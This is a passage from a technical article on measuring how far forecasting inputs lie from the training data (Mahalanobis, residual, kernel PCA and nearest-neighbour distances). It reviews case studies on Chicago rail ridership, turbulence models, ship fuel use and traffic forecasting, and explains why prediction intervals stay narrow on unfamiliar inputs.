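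The first component accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95%, so a developer who keeps 95% of the variance would drop the second. The mismatched day's retained distance, whether plain or Mahalanobis, is then zero, the same as for a perfectly average day. Only the residual distance shows that the day is unusual. It is 2.12, or 6.7 times the standard deviation of the training data along the dropped component (√0.1 = 0.32). Dropping components is safe only if someone also checks the residual against its own reference distribution. Some software reports both distances by default. R Documentation's *Compute score and orthogonal distances for Principal Components* describes a function that computes the distance within the components and the distance from them, each with its own cutoff.

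Ash and colleagues work on JMP, a statistics program that lets users adjust a model's inputs with sliders or search for the inputs that give the highest prediction. In a medical example, they fitted a linear model of disease progression to data from diabetes patients and searched for its maximum. The search ended at a patient with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol. Each predictor was within its recorded range, but the combination was impossible because LDL is part of the total. They measured the patient's distance from the training data with leverage, a statistic from linear regression that always rises with the Mahalanobis distance. The patient's leverage was 8.62, while the highest value in the training data was 0.18.

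### A Chicago train station in 2016 and 2020

*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a chapter of the textbook *Tidy Modeling with R*, applies the method to a model that forecasts how many people enter Chicago's Clark and Lake train station each day. The data cover 5,698 days, from 22 January 2001 to 28 August 2016. The authors kept the last 14 days for testing and fitted a linear regression to the rest. The predictors were earlier passenger numbers at 20 stations, including Clark and Lake, and features of the date. Because the stations' numbers are highly correlated, the authors condensed them into ten variables with partial least squares, which resembles PCA but chooses combinations of predictors that help predict the outcome.

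The model's RMSE was 865 passengers for the two test weeks in August 2016, at a station with about 21,000 passengers on a typical weekday. The same model had an RMSE of 17,200 passengers for two weeks in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the first six days of each period, with passengers in thousands.

| Day | Forecast, August 2016 | Actual | Distance | Forecast, June 2020 | Actual | Distance |
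|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20.3 | 20.6 | 4.88 | 20.1 | 0.002 | 9.39 |
| Tuesday | 21.3 | 21.0 | 5.21 | 21.4 | 0.005 | 9.40 |
| Wednesday | 21.4 | 21.0 | 5.19 | 21.5 | 0.566 | 9.30 |
| Thursday | 21.4 | 21.3 | 5.00 | 21.3 | 1.66 | 9.30 |
| Friday | 20.9 | 20.4 | 4.36 | 20.7 | 1.95 | 9.29 |
| Saturday | 7.52 | 6.22 | 4.10 | 9.04 | 1.08 | 10.1 |

The forecasts for the two periods were almost the same, so nobody could have told from them that anything was wrong in 2020. The model's 95% prediction intervals were also about as wide as before, because the width given by their formula increases too slowly with distance from the training data.

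Keeping 99% of the variance in the 20 station predictors took nine principal components. Half of the training days had distances below 3.7. The six days in August 2016 ranked between the 55th and 71st percentiles, well within the normal range, while the five weekdays in June 2020 ranked at the 99.7th or 99.8th percentile. The chapter recommends either withholding forecasts for days this distant or treating those forecasts with scepticism.

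But the distance did not track the day-to-day differences within June. It was 9.39 on the Monday, when 2 people entered the station, and 9.29 on the Friday, when 1,950 did. The station was probably almost entirely closed on the first two days, when only 2 and 5 people entered, and a forecaster could not have known that from earlier passenger numbers.

At a percentile of 99.7, at least one training day was farther out than the June weekdays, and there may have been as many as 57. The percentile comes from an R package called applicable, which does not count the days farther out. Code in its source file *R/helpers.R* (2024) summarises the training distances by their whole percentiles and interpolates in a straight line between them. A result of 99.7 therefore means that the new distance is seven-tenths of the way from the 99th percentile to the distance of the farthest training day. The number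 of days farther out need not be 0.3% of 5,684, or 17.

The chapter prints a percentile of "1" for Saturday 6 June, which means 100%, not 1%. The code returns the fraction 1 for any distance greater than the largest training distance, although the package reports other percentiles on a scale from 0 to 100. That Saturday was therefore farther out than every day in the training data. Because the scales are mixed, a program that flags every percentile above 99 would flag the five weekdays but miss the Saturday, the most extreme day.

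Even on a consistent scale, the percentile cannot rise above 100. An input slightly beyond the farthest training case gets the same percentile as one ten times as far away, so it makes sense to record the distance as well.

### Whether the package scales its distance

The manual for the R package *applicable* (Gotti and Kuhn, 2026) describes the distance as a "multivariate distance between each principal component and its mean". It does not specify whether this is the plain or the Mahalanobis distance.

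The distances in the Chicago case are plain Euclidean distances. The package's source code, in *R/helpers.R*, subtracts the training mean from each score, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, without dividing by a standard deviation. The R Project routine that computes the scores does not divide them by their standard deviations either, although the package does standardise the original predictors. The changelog from tidymodels (2026), the project that develops the package, lists no change to this calculation up to version 0.2.1, released in February 2026.

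The average squared plain distance of the training cases is almost exactly the sum of the retained eigenvalues. For Chicago, that sum is at least 99% of 20, and its square root, about 4.45, is the distance of a typical training day. The June 2020 weekdays were about twice as far out.

The calculation would overlook a day when passenger numbers at one station fell two standard deviations below their mean while the other 19 stations were exactly average. Such a day would be very odd, because the stations normally rise and fall together, but its plain distance would be at most 2, well below the training median of 3.7. A Mahalanobis distance on all 20 components would probably flag it, as it does the mismatched day at the two stations.

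Adding up many components can also hide a large deviation on one of them. A tidymodels guide to the package uses data on 2,930 properties in Ames, Iowa, where keeping 95% of the variance took 44 components. Some newly built houses were extreme on the first component, largely because of their year of construction, but the total distances the guide reports for them were only at the 5th and 45th percentiles. The guide concludes that the houses are not outside the mainstream of the data. This is reasonable for the houses as a whole, but a price model that relies heavily on the year of construction could still be extrapolating. The package also reports a percentile for each component, which would show the deviation on the first.

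### Clusters with an empty middle

All of these distances are measured from a single centre, which may have no data near it. In the Chicago chapter's plot of passenger numbers at two of the stations, the days form two separate clusters, one for weekdays and one for weekends.

For example, suppose a station has about 20,000 passengers on each weekday and 6,000 on each weekend day, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each group. The overall mean is (5 × 20,000 + 2 × 6,000)/7 = 16,000, and the overall standard deviation is about 6,400. A normal weekday is then 0.6 standard deviations from the mean, and a normal weekend day is 1.6. The station has never had a day with around 16,000 passengers, but a day with exactly that number would have a distance of zero and so score as more typical than either.

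The hotel's early opening in March is the same kind of case, and it also passes the convex hull test. Replacing the plain distance with the Mahalanobis distance does not help, because the centre is still in the gap. Ash and colleagues designed their method to catch broken correlations, and they leave gaps between clusters to future work.

If developers know the groups, they can measure the distance from each group's centre separately, using that group's own spread, and keep the smallest. The day with 16,000 passengers is four standard deviations from the weekday mean and ten from the weekend mean, so its distance is 4. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that did this for image classifiers, with one centre per class. A forecaster's training data do not always come with group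 labels.

### Curved data and kernel PCA

Principal components are straight directions, so they describe curved data poorly. For example, the time of day can be encoded as a position on a circle. After standardisation, every time of day is at a distance of √2 from the centre of the circle, while the centre, which corresponds to no time, has a distance of zero. The residual distance doesn't reveal the problem either. Both components have the same variance, so a developer who wants to retain 95% of the variance has to keep both, and the residual is then zero for every point.

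Transforming the inputs can straighten the curve. Squaring both coordinates turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁², z₂²). Every point on the circle satisfies z₁² + z₂² = 2, so the transformed training points all lie on a straight line. One component now accounts for all of their variance, and their residual distances are zero. The centre stays at (0, 0), where its residual distance from that line is √2 ≈ 1.41, so it stands out from the training points.

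Kernel PCA generalizes this idea. It transforms the inputs with some function Φ, runs PCA on the transformed data, and uses the residual distance there. The developer usually chooses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the inner product Φ(a)·Φ(b) without computing Φ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is close to 1 for inputs near each other and close to 0 for inputs far apart. With a suitable γ, the method can also detect a point in the gap between clusters, because that point is similar to none of the training cases.

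How well kernel PCA detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the choice of kernel. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) applied it to image classifiers, using the vector of numbers that a trained network computes for each image just before its final layer. The residual distance from ordinary PCA separated familiar from unfamiliar images poorly, and so did kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel alone. Kernel PCA worked much better when they first divided each vector by its length, a step known as the cosine kernel. In a follow-up paper, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection: Non-Linear Kernel Selection and Approximation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain that unfamiliar images tend to produce vectors of a different length, so subtracting the training mean puts them in a misleading position.

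This remedy may not carry over to forecasting. Dividing by length makes (3, 3) and (30, 30) identical, so an alarm built this way could not distinguish an ordinary day from one with ten times the demand. Forecasters need that warning because a network's output can keep growing along a familiar direction. The evidence for the remedy comes from image classifiers, so separate tests would be needed to find which kernel works for a forecaster.

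Kernel PCA also requires a lot of computation, because it compares every training case with every other one. The 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet would require a matrix with about 1.6 trillion entries. Fang and colleagues avoid building this matrix by approximating Φ with a limited number of explicit features and running ordinary PCA on those.

### Outliers in the training data

A few faulty records can inflate the measured spread of the training data so much that unusual inputs look ordinary. Suppose 99 of 100 records of a predictor have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last has a value of 100 because of a sensor fault. All 100 records together have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. A new value of 8 is eight standard deviations from the mean of the other 99 records, but only 0.7 standard deviations from the mean of all 100. The faulty record also sets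 the maximum distance in the reference distribution, so no value between 1 and 100 can rank beyond the training data.

With several predictors, an outlier can also rotate the first component towards itself, which changes every score. Developers can delete faulty records before the analysis or estimate the centre and spread with methods that give extreme cases little influence, such as the median. Deleting genuine records is risky. If the forecaster was trained on a real flood or holiday, leaving that event out of the reference distribution makes the next one appear farther from the training data than it is.

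### More predictors than cases

The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the variance in every direction. If there are at least as many predictors as training cases, the data do not vary in some directions. The corresponding eigenvalues are zero, so the formula divides by zero. Dropping those directions does not solve the problem, because every training case is then usually at the same distance from the mean.

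For example, with two predictors and three training cases, each case has a squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly 4/3, whatever triangle the three points form. Dividing by the variances turns every triangle into an equilateral one, whose corners are equally far from the centre. In general, when n training cases spread in n − 1 directions, each has a squared distance of (n − 1)²/n. The reference distribution then consists of a single value, so ranking a new case against it gives almost no information.

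The problem begins well before the number of predictors reaches the number of cases. With 20 normally distributed predictors and 100 training cases, the average squared distance is 19.8 for the training cases but 25.6 for new cases from the same population. The new cases score farther out only because the components and variances were fitted to the training cases. In the Chicago data, with 5,684 days and 20 predictors, this effect is negligible.

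Ash and colleagues' reply is the regularised T². They replace the covariance matrix S with a weighted average of S and a matrix that keeps the predictors' variances but sets all their correlations to zero:

S_reg = (1 − w) · S + w · diag(S)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a formula by Schäfer and Strimmer determines it from the data. If w is above zero and every predictor varies, no eigenvalue of S_reg is zero, so the distance exists.

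In the two-station example, a weight of 0.2 reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72 and changes the eigenvalues to 1.72 and 0.28. The Mahalanobis distance of the mismatched day falls from 6.71 to 4.01, and that of the festival day rises slightly, from 2.05 to 2.16. A day that breaks the correlation therefore stands out less. Ash and colleagues consider this sensible when data are scarce, because a correlation in a small sample may be due to chance.

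In tests on simulated data, the limit was the mean of the training T² values plus three standard deviations. The false alarm rate was below 5% in every scenario, but the method detected few of the mildly extrapolated points. Detection was also poor when 100 predictors far outnumbered the cases, though it improved as the number of cases grew. Regularisation thus makes the distance computable, but it cannot supply information about correlations that is missing from the data.

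They also applied it to a factory that makes steel drive shafts, with records of 6,253 production runs. A neural network predicted which runs would fail, and the software searched for the process settings with the lowest predicted risk. Without a limit on the distance, the search chose settings that broke many of the correlations in the data. With the limit, it found settings much more like those of past runs, and the predicted results were practically as good.

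### Which predictors to measure

A distance reflects only the variables used to compute it. The Chicago calculation used the 20 station predictors and left out the date, although every date in June 2020 was later than any in the training data. It also used the original passenger numbers, while the forecaster used the ten variables from partial least squares. According to the chapter, developers could compute the distance from those ten variables instead.

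The two versions can disagree. The earlier toy network computes 10 + x₁ + x₂ from two predictors that always rose and fell together in training. The input (3, −3) is far from the training data in terms of the original predictors, but its sum, the only quantity the network uses, is exactly average. A distance based on the sum would give no warning, which is right if the outcome depends only on the sum but wrong if the broken pattern is a sign that something else has changed. A distance based on the original predictors would give a warning in both cases, but it would also respond to variables that have nothing to do with the outcome.

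For images, whether detection works can depend on the choice of features. Zamzmi and colleagues wanted to detect when a system meant for chest X-rays received another kind of medical image. Simple statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of each image's brightness, were not enough to distinguish chest X-rays from other images. Using features from a trained neural network, they reached an accuracy of 0.995.

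For the Chicago data, the chapter suggests trying both the original predictors and the condensed ones to see which gives more relevant results. To compare them, the developer needs cases with known outcomes to check whether forecasts with larger distances also had larger errors.

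## Whether distance from the training data predicts forecast error

Distance from the training data is a useful warning only if errors tend to be larger at larger distances. At the Chicago station, distances and errors were both much larger in June 2020 than in August 2016, but that compares only two fortnights at one station. Studies with more cases have had mixed results. Distance rose with error in most tests on turbulent flows and simulated maps, but it matched the errors poorly for ships' fuel use, and a related measure did not identify the worst conditions for road traffic.

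### Turbulent flows

Engineers usually simulate turbulent flow with equations for the average motion of the fluid, plus an approximation for the effect of the fluctuations. The approximation is unreliable in some places, for example where the flow separates from a surface. Researchers therefore train machine learning models on flows for which they also have detailed simulations, then use the models to correct the faster, averaged simulation of a new flow.

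In 2015, Ling and Templeton trained random forests to predict where in a flow the usual approximations would fail. *A Priori Assessment of Prediction Confidence for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Ling and Templeton found significantly higher errors at points with large Mahalanobis distances from the training data. They did not examine in depth how closely distance and error correlate for different training and test flows.

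Wu and colleagues did this for one test flow, which passes over a row of identical hills at a Reynolds number of 10,595. The Reynolds number measures how strong a fluid's momentum is relative to its viscosity. They trained a random forest separately on each of seven other flows. The forest used ten features of the average flow to predict the low-compute simulation's error in anisotropy, or how much the fluctuations differ between directions.

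The table gives the correlation between the size of the error and each of two measures of distance from the training data, at points within the test flow. The first measure is a point's Mahalanobis distance, ranked among the distances of the training points. The second uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training point and adds the curves up. A point counts as distant if the sum is low there.

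| Training flow | Mahalanobis distance | Kernel density distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same hills, Reynolds number 5,600 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Same hills, 2,800 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Same hills, 1,400 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Curved step | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Narrowing and widening channel | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Sharp step | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Wavy channel, 360 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

Points farther from the training data had larger errors in most cases, but the relation was loose. If the reported correlations are ordinary linear ones, 0.42 means distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in error, and 0.70 means 49%. The kernel density distance correlated more strongly with error than the Mahalanobis distance in every case. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that the training data form a single bell-shaped cloud, which also works poorly for clusters with an empty middle.

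The correlation nearly vanished for the wavy channel, the training flow least like the test flow. Almost every test point then had a Mahalanobis percentile close to the maximum, so the percentile could not separate points with large errors from points with even larger ones. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the forest's predictions were by then no better than guesses, so its error had stopped rising with distance. The correlation was also fairly weak for the most similar training flow, because most of the error came from causes other than extrapolation.

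Averaged over the whole flow, errors were larger when the model was trained on flows farther from the test flow. This result could help an engineer choose training data, but it comes from one test flow and one type of model.

### The nearest training case and the area of applicability

Environmental scientists often measure something, such as the number of worms in the soil, at a limited set of places and use a model to fill in the rest of the map. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposed deciding which parts of such a map to trust by measuring the distance from each new case to the nearest training case, instead of to the centre of the data.

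The calculation starts by standardising each predictor and multiplying it by its importance to the model. They measured importance by how much the model's squared error rose when they shuffled that predictor's values. A predictor that the model hardly uses therefore adds little to the distance. The dissimilarity index of a new case is

DI = d / d̄

where d is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

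For example, suppose a model has one predictor, with the training values 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. The average distance between pairs is 6.53. A new value of 7 is 4 away from the nearest training value, so its index is 4/6.53 = 0.61. A new value of 2.5 has an index of 0.08. Distance from the mean would rank the two new values the other way round, because the mean is 7.

Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation to turn the index into a yes-or-no rule. Developers divide the training data into groups, called folds, and predict each fold with a model fitted to the others. The index of a training case uses its nearest neighbour in a different fold, because cases in its own fold were not used to fit the model that predicted it. The area of applicability is the set of places whose index is no higher than a threshold taken from these training values. Within this area, the model's average error should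 match its cross-validation error.

They chose the threshold with 972 simulations on maps of Europe. Each simulation created an outcome from real climate data, sampled it at 25 to 100 places and trained a random forest on the sample. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the actual error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. Outside the area, the actual error was considerably higher. In one simulation they describe in detail, where outcomes ranged from 0 to 1, the RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the index and the absolute error in that simulation was 0.71 with the importance weights and 0.62 without them.

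The published version of *Predicting into unknown space?* replaced this threshold with the largest training value after removing outliers. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, gives the rule as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The boundary also depends on how the developer forms the folds. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 samples in 50 tight clusters. Random folds put near-duplicates in both the training and test data, much as a random split did with the icebreaker's records. They gave an RMSE of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, where the actual error was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an RMSE of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the actual error was 0.043. Each estimate was about right for its own area, but a user who applied the lower estimate to the larger area would have expected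 about half the error that occurred.

The index has two weaknesses. Replacing a predictor with its logarithm does not change a random forest's predictions, but it can change the index greatly. A single isolated training case can also make nearby cases count as close to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore describes a second measure, the number of training cases within the threshold distance.

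The turbulence studies and the maps test predictions for a new flow or a new place, not forecasts over time. The simulated maps are also a favourable test of distance as a warning of error, because their outcomes are computed exactly from the climate data by one rule for all of Europe. They contain no random variation and no concept shift, so missing training data cause most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation between distance and error where the predictors explain the outcome less well. They also say that a large index means the error is unknown, not necessarily large.

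### Fuel use of ships

Results were less favourable on real outcomes. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) predicted ships' annual fuel use from their characteristics and hourly tracking data. The data covered 2019 to 2021, with 2,443 annual records for dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as ore and grain, and 1,036 for container ships. The models ranged from the engineering formula behind official emissions estimates to random forests and boosted trees.

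They computed the Mahalanobis distance separately for each model's own inputs. For each training record, they calculated the mean and covariance without that record, which removes most of the bias that makes new records look farther away than training records. They counted a record as outside the training data if its distance exceeded the 95th percentile of the training distances, so about 5% of new records from the same distribution as the training data should also be counted as outside it.

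To create unfamiliar cases with known outcomes, the study sorted the ships by size, by distance travelled, and by the cube of speed relative to the ship's rated speed. It trained each model on three quarters of the fleet and tested it on the remaining quarter. The table gives the share of held-out dry bulk records beyond the threshold for two sets of inputs. Pure machine learning models, including tree-based ones, used the broad set. The engineering set was used in a regression that keeps most of the engineering formula and estimates only two coefficients.

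| Held-out quarter | Broad inputs | Engineering inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ships | 32% | 15% |
| Largest ships | 45% | 2% |
| Shortest distances | 15% | 0% |
| Longest distances | 13% | 86% |
| Slowest ships | 19% | 2% |
| Fastest ships | 3% | 10% |

The tree-based models predicted too much fuel for the smallest ships and too little for the largest, and many of these ships' records exceeded the threshold for distance from the training data. The models erred in a similar way for the shortest and longest distances travelled, although far fewer of those records exceeded the threshold. For the longest distances travelled, 86% of the engineering regression's records exceeded the threshold, yet such regressions tended to do better than the trees. They add up engine load hour by hour, so doubling a ship's sailing time roughly doubles its predicted fuel use, as it should. Kasahara and colleagues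 conclude that the tree-based models' errors corresponded little to the distance statistics.

They also used a second statistic, which counts how far records lie beyond the threshold:

E = (1/σ) · average of max(0, log₁₀ D² − log₁₀ q₉₅)

Here D² is a record's squared distance, q₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the squared training distances, and σ is the standard deviation of log₁₀ D² in the training data. Unlike a percentile, E keeps rising as records move farther out, but it did not match the tree-based models' errors any better.

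Distance was consistent with the errors in the most extreme test, in which models trained on one type of ship predicted the other. For the broad inputs, 90% of dry bulk records and all container records were beyond the threshold, and the pure machine learning models did worst. But a version of the engineering regression with more freedom to fit its coefficients predicted too little fuel for the fastest quarter of container ships, and the distance statistics did not single out this failure.

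### A flat response to speed

Kasahara and colleagues also tested the models' predictions for every ship sailing faster or slower over the same distance. Engine power rises with roughly the cube of speed, and time at sea is inversely proportional to speed, so the main engine's fuel use rises with about the square of speed, ignoring changes in engine efficiency. Sailing 10% slower therefore saves about 19% of that fuel. The pure machine learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use for dry bulk ships. Using that prediction in a cost-benefit calculation turned the gain from slower sailing into a loss.

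Distance from the training data was almost no help in predicting this. With the broad inputs, 6% of records exceeded the distance threshold when speeds were 10% lower, and 5% did when speeds were 10% higher. The share in the training data was also 5%. With the engineering inputs, 22% exceeded the threshold at the higher speeds, even though that regression responded much more like the engineering formula.

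Trees predict a constant beyond their last threshold, which could explain a flat response. To test this, the team replaced the reported fuel use with the output of the engineering formula, so that the correct response was known. Linear models trained on these artificial outcomes recovered that response exactly. Tree-based models deviated from it towards the ends of the speed range, boosted trees the most, but far too little to explain the nearly flat response on real data. Extrapolation was therefore only a modest part of the problem, and measurement error did not explain the rest.

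This evidence has its own limits. No one observed the same ships at the altered speeds, so the engineering formula used as the benchmark may be wrong. For the held-out quarters, the main measure was the error in total fuel use, where overestimates for some ships cancel underestimates for others. A relation between each ship's distance from the training data and its forecast error might therefore not show up in the totals.

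### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi and colleagues tested whether the size of a distribution shift predicts the loss of accuracy. They used Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two forecasters pretrained on a large mixed collection of series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining. The data came from 1,248 road sensors in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego. The Los Angeles and Bay Area sensors measured speed, while the San Diego sensors counted vehicles every 15 minutes. Each model used the last 512 readings to forecast the next 12.

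In each region they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a separate group in another location. This gave nine shifts. They measured the severity of each one in three ways. The main measure was the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of readings:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ | F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u) | du

F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the first set lies, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for the second set. For two samples of equal size, W₁ is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank. The samples 10, 20, 30 and 12, 22, 38 differ by 2, 2 and 8, so W₁ is 4. The second measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the third was the difference between the means.

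The table shows how much the forecasts' mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of sign, changed from the reference condition to the shifted one. Severity is comparable only within a region, because the units differ between regions.

| Region and shift | Severity (W₁) | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
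| Los Angeles, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Accuracy improved in seven of the nine shifts. The shift to off-peak hours was the most severe in every region, yet both models were much more accurate there. The shift to weekends was the least severe in San Diego, yet errors rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM. Bishi and colleagues resampled the calendar days and found 95% intervals of 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so the rise for TimesFM could be chance.

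They scaled the severities within each region, averaged the two models and computed a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The correlation was −0.47 (p = 0.20), meaning that a fifth of all possible orderings of the nine shifts would give a correlation at least that far from zero. The other two measures gave −0.25 and −0.41, which are also compatible with chance. The data therefore do not establish that more severe shifts do less harm, and nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

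The correlation was negative largely because off-peak traffic was easy to forecast. To account for this, Bishi and colleagues compared the models with a simple historical average of past traffic. The rank correlation between severity and the models' loss of advantage over that average was 0.02. San Diego weekends remained the worst case on this measure. The group of other sensors in Los Angeles no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average lost even more accuracy there than the models did.

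Some results depend on how the team divided the data. With other ways of grouping the San Diego sensors, the shift to a new location raised errors instead of lowering them. All the evidence comes from two models tested on traffic data.

### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

In San Diego, Chronos-2 failed mostly on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2% higher. The length of the input window may be one reason. Its 512 readings cover just over five days, so on a Saturday morning they are almost all from weekdays, while on a Sunday morning they include a full Saturday. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Los Angeles windows were even shorter and weekends there caused no similar rise in error.

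Bishi and colleagues tried several fixes. One used a small additional module to adapt Chronos-2 to each new window. They had trained the module on weekdays, where it reduced the model's training loss by 13.1%, but on weekends it raised the mean absolute error from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles per 15 minutes. Shortening the input to 48 hours changed the weekend error by about 3%, and shortening it to 24 hours raised that error sharply for both models.

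Three versions of Graph WaveNet, a neural network that also uses the connections between sensors, were retrained on equal amounts of the San Diego data. The version trained only on weekdays had a weekend error of 29.27, against 15.60 for the one trained only on weekends and 15.35 for the one trained on a mixture. The weekday version therefore failed because it lacked weekend data, not because it had too little data overall. Adding per-window normalisation to a weekday version narrowed the relative gap between weekday and weekend errors, but the weekend error was still 27.85.

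A simple rule based on the timestamp worked better. For weekdays and weekends separately, it used whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had the lowest error on validation data, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. The rule's weekend error on the test data was 21.57, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Graph WaveNet trained on the full data still did better, with 16.21. The rule needs past outcomes from both conditions, so it would not help with a condition that has never occurred.

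### Why distance and error come apart

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile after splitting the expected squared error for an input x into two parts:

E[(y − ŷ(x))²] = Var(y|x) + (E[y|x] − ŷ(x))²

Expected squared forecast error has two parts. The first is the variance of the outcomes that follow the same input, which no model with these predictors can remove. The second is the squared gap between the forecast and the average of those outcomes. Distance from the training data affects only the second part, since it doesn't measure how variable the outcomes are. Off-peak traffic can therefore differ greatly from peak traffic and still be easier to forecast. In the simulated maps, the first part was zero, so distance was much more likely to track the error.

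Even the second part depends on the model as well as the distance. All the models of the tank predicted the volume at the same input, x = 15, but if the tank was large, their errors ranged from 0 to 20 cubic metres. The engineering regression for ships stayed fairly accurate far from its training data because its assumed form still held.

A distance can also reflect changes that do not affect the model's error. If every sensor counts 1,000 more vehicles, W₁ rises by 1,000, but a model with per-window normalisation adds 1,000 to its forecast and makes the same error as before. This does not fully explain the traffic results, though. When Bishi and colleagues recalculated the distances from the standardised windows that the models receive, the correlations were still negative, at −0.56 for W₁ and −0.44 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

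Concept shift can increase the error even when the input doesn't change. For the San Diego weekends, the models received past traffic but not the day of the week. Similar windows of past traffic on a Thursday evening and a Friday evening can precede quite different mornings. If the window is the only input, this is a change in P(Y|X), which no distance between windows can detect. Adding the day of the week as a predictor makes it a change in the input, which is why the timestamp rule could use it.

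### One input or two sets of data

The Mahalanobis distance and dissimilarity index in the turbulence and ship studies describe one input and can be computed before each forecast. In the traffic study, Bishi and colleagues instead used Wasserstein distance (W₁) to compare two whole sets of readings. Both sets came from the same test period, so W₁ did not measure how far either was from the training data of Chronos-2 or TimesFM. The study shows that the severity of a shift between two conditions is a poor guide to how much it harms the forecasts, but it did not test whether unusual individual windows have larger errors.

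One kind of distance can be large while the other is small. Off-peak readings occur every day, so a large W₁ between peak and off-peak hours does not mean that any single input is unfamiliar. One unusual day among 10,000 ordinary ones barely changes W₁, although its own distance may be very large. W₁ also does not depend on the order of the readings. If the morning rush moves to the afternoon and the readings keep the same values, W₁ is zero even though the pattern is new to the forecaster.

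How well distance predicts error also depends on whether the comparison is between datasets or within one. Bishi and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the error of pretrained forecasters across separate datasets. They expect differences in level and scale to contribute more to the distance between datasets than to the distance between conditions within one traffic network. A distance that helps to choose between datasets may therefore not help to predict the days on which a forecaster will make large errors.

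Developers can estimate the relation between distance and error from cases with known outcomes instead of assuming a fixed one. The published version of *Predicting into unknown space?* relates the dissimilarity index to cross-validation errors and uses the result to map the expected error. A forecaster's developer could do the same with a series of later periods held out from training. But such an estimate needs enough cases at large distances. In Chicago, at most 57 of the 5,684 training days were farther out than the weekdays of June 2020, so an estimate for that distance would have relied on very few days, all from before COVID-19.

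## Why prediction intervals stay narrow on unfamiliar inputs

Many forecasters give each forecast a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. This interval often barely widens on unfamiliar inputs, because most methods set its width from errors on past cases, which include few or no such inputs. Users may therefore need a separate measure of how far an input is from the training data.

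### The linear regression interval

Linear regression has an exact formula for the interval:

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + h)

Here s is the estimated standard deviation of the outcomes around the fitted line, and t is a multiplier close to 1.96 for a 95% interval when there are many training cases. The 1 under the root stands for the random variation of the new outcome. The leverage h stands for the uncertainty about the fitted coefficients, and it depends on the number of training cases n and the input's Mahalanobis distance D:

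h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

With 5,684 training days, as at the Chicago station, an input at D = 10 has a leverage of 1/5,684 + 100/5,683, or about 0.018. The square root of 1.018 is 1.009, so the interval is less than 1% wider than at the centre of the data. If the model had ten normally distributed predictors, fewer than one day in a quadrillion would be that far out. The interval would be twice as wide at a distance of about 131. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* gives intervals about 8,300 passengers wide for the Monday in August 2016 and 8,400 for the Monday in June 2020.

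The formula assumes that the relation is linear everywhere, that the errors are independent and normal with the same variance, and that new outcomes follow the same relation as old ones. Under those assumptions, a large dataset determines the line precisely even far from the centre, so h rightly shrinks as n grows. The formula has no term for the chance that the relation bends or has changed, which stays the same however large n is.

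Suppose the engineer's eleven tank readings scatter around y = 2x with a standard deviation of 0.1 cubic metres. At x = 15 the leverage is 1, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 29.7 to 30.3. This interval is 35% wider than the one at the centre of the readings, but its lower end is still 9.7 cubic metres above 20, the volume if the tank is full.

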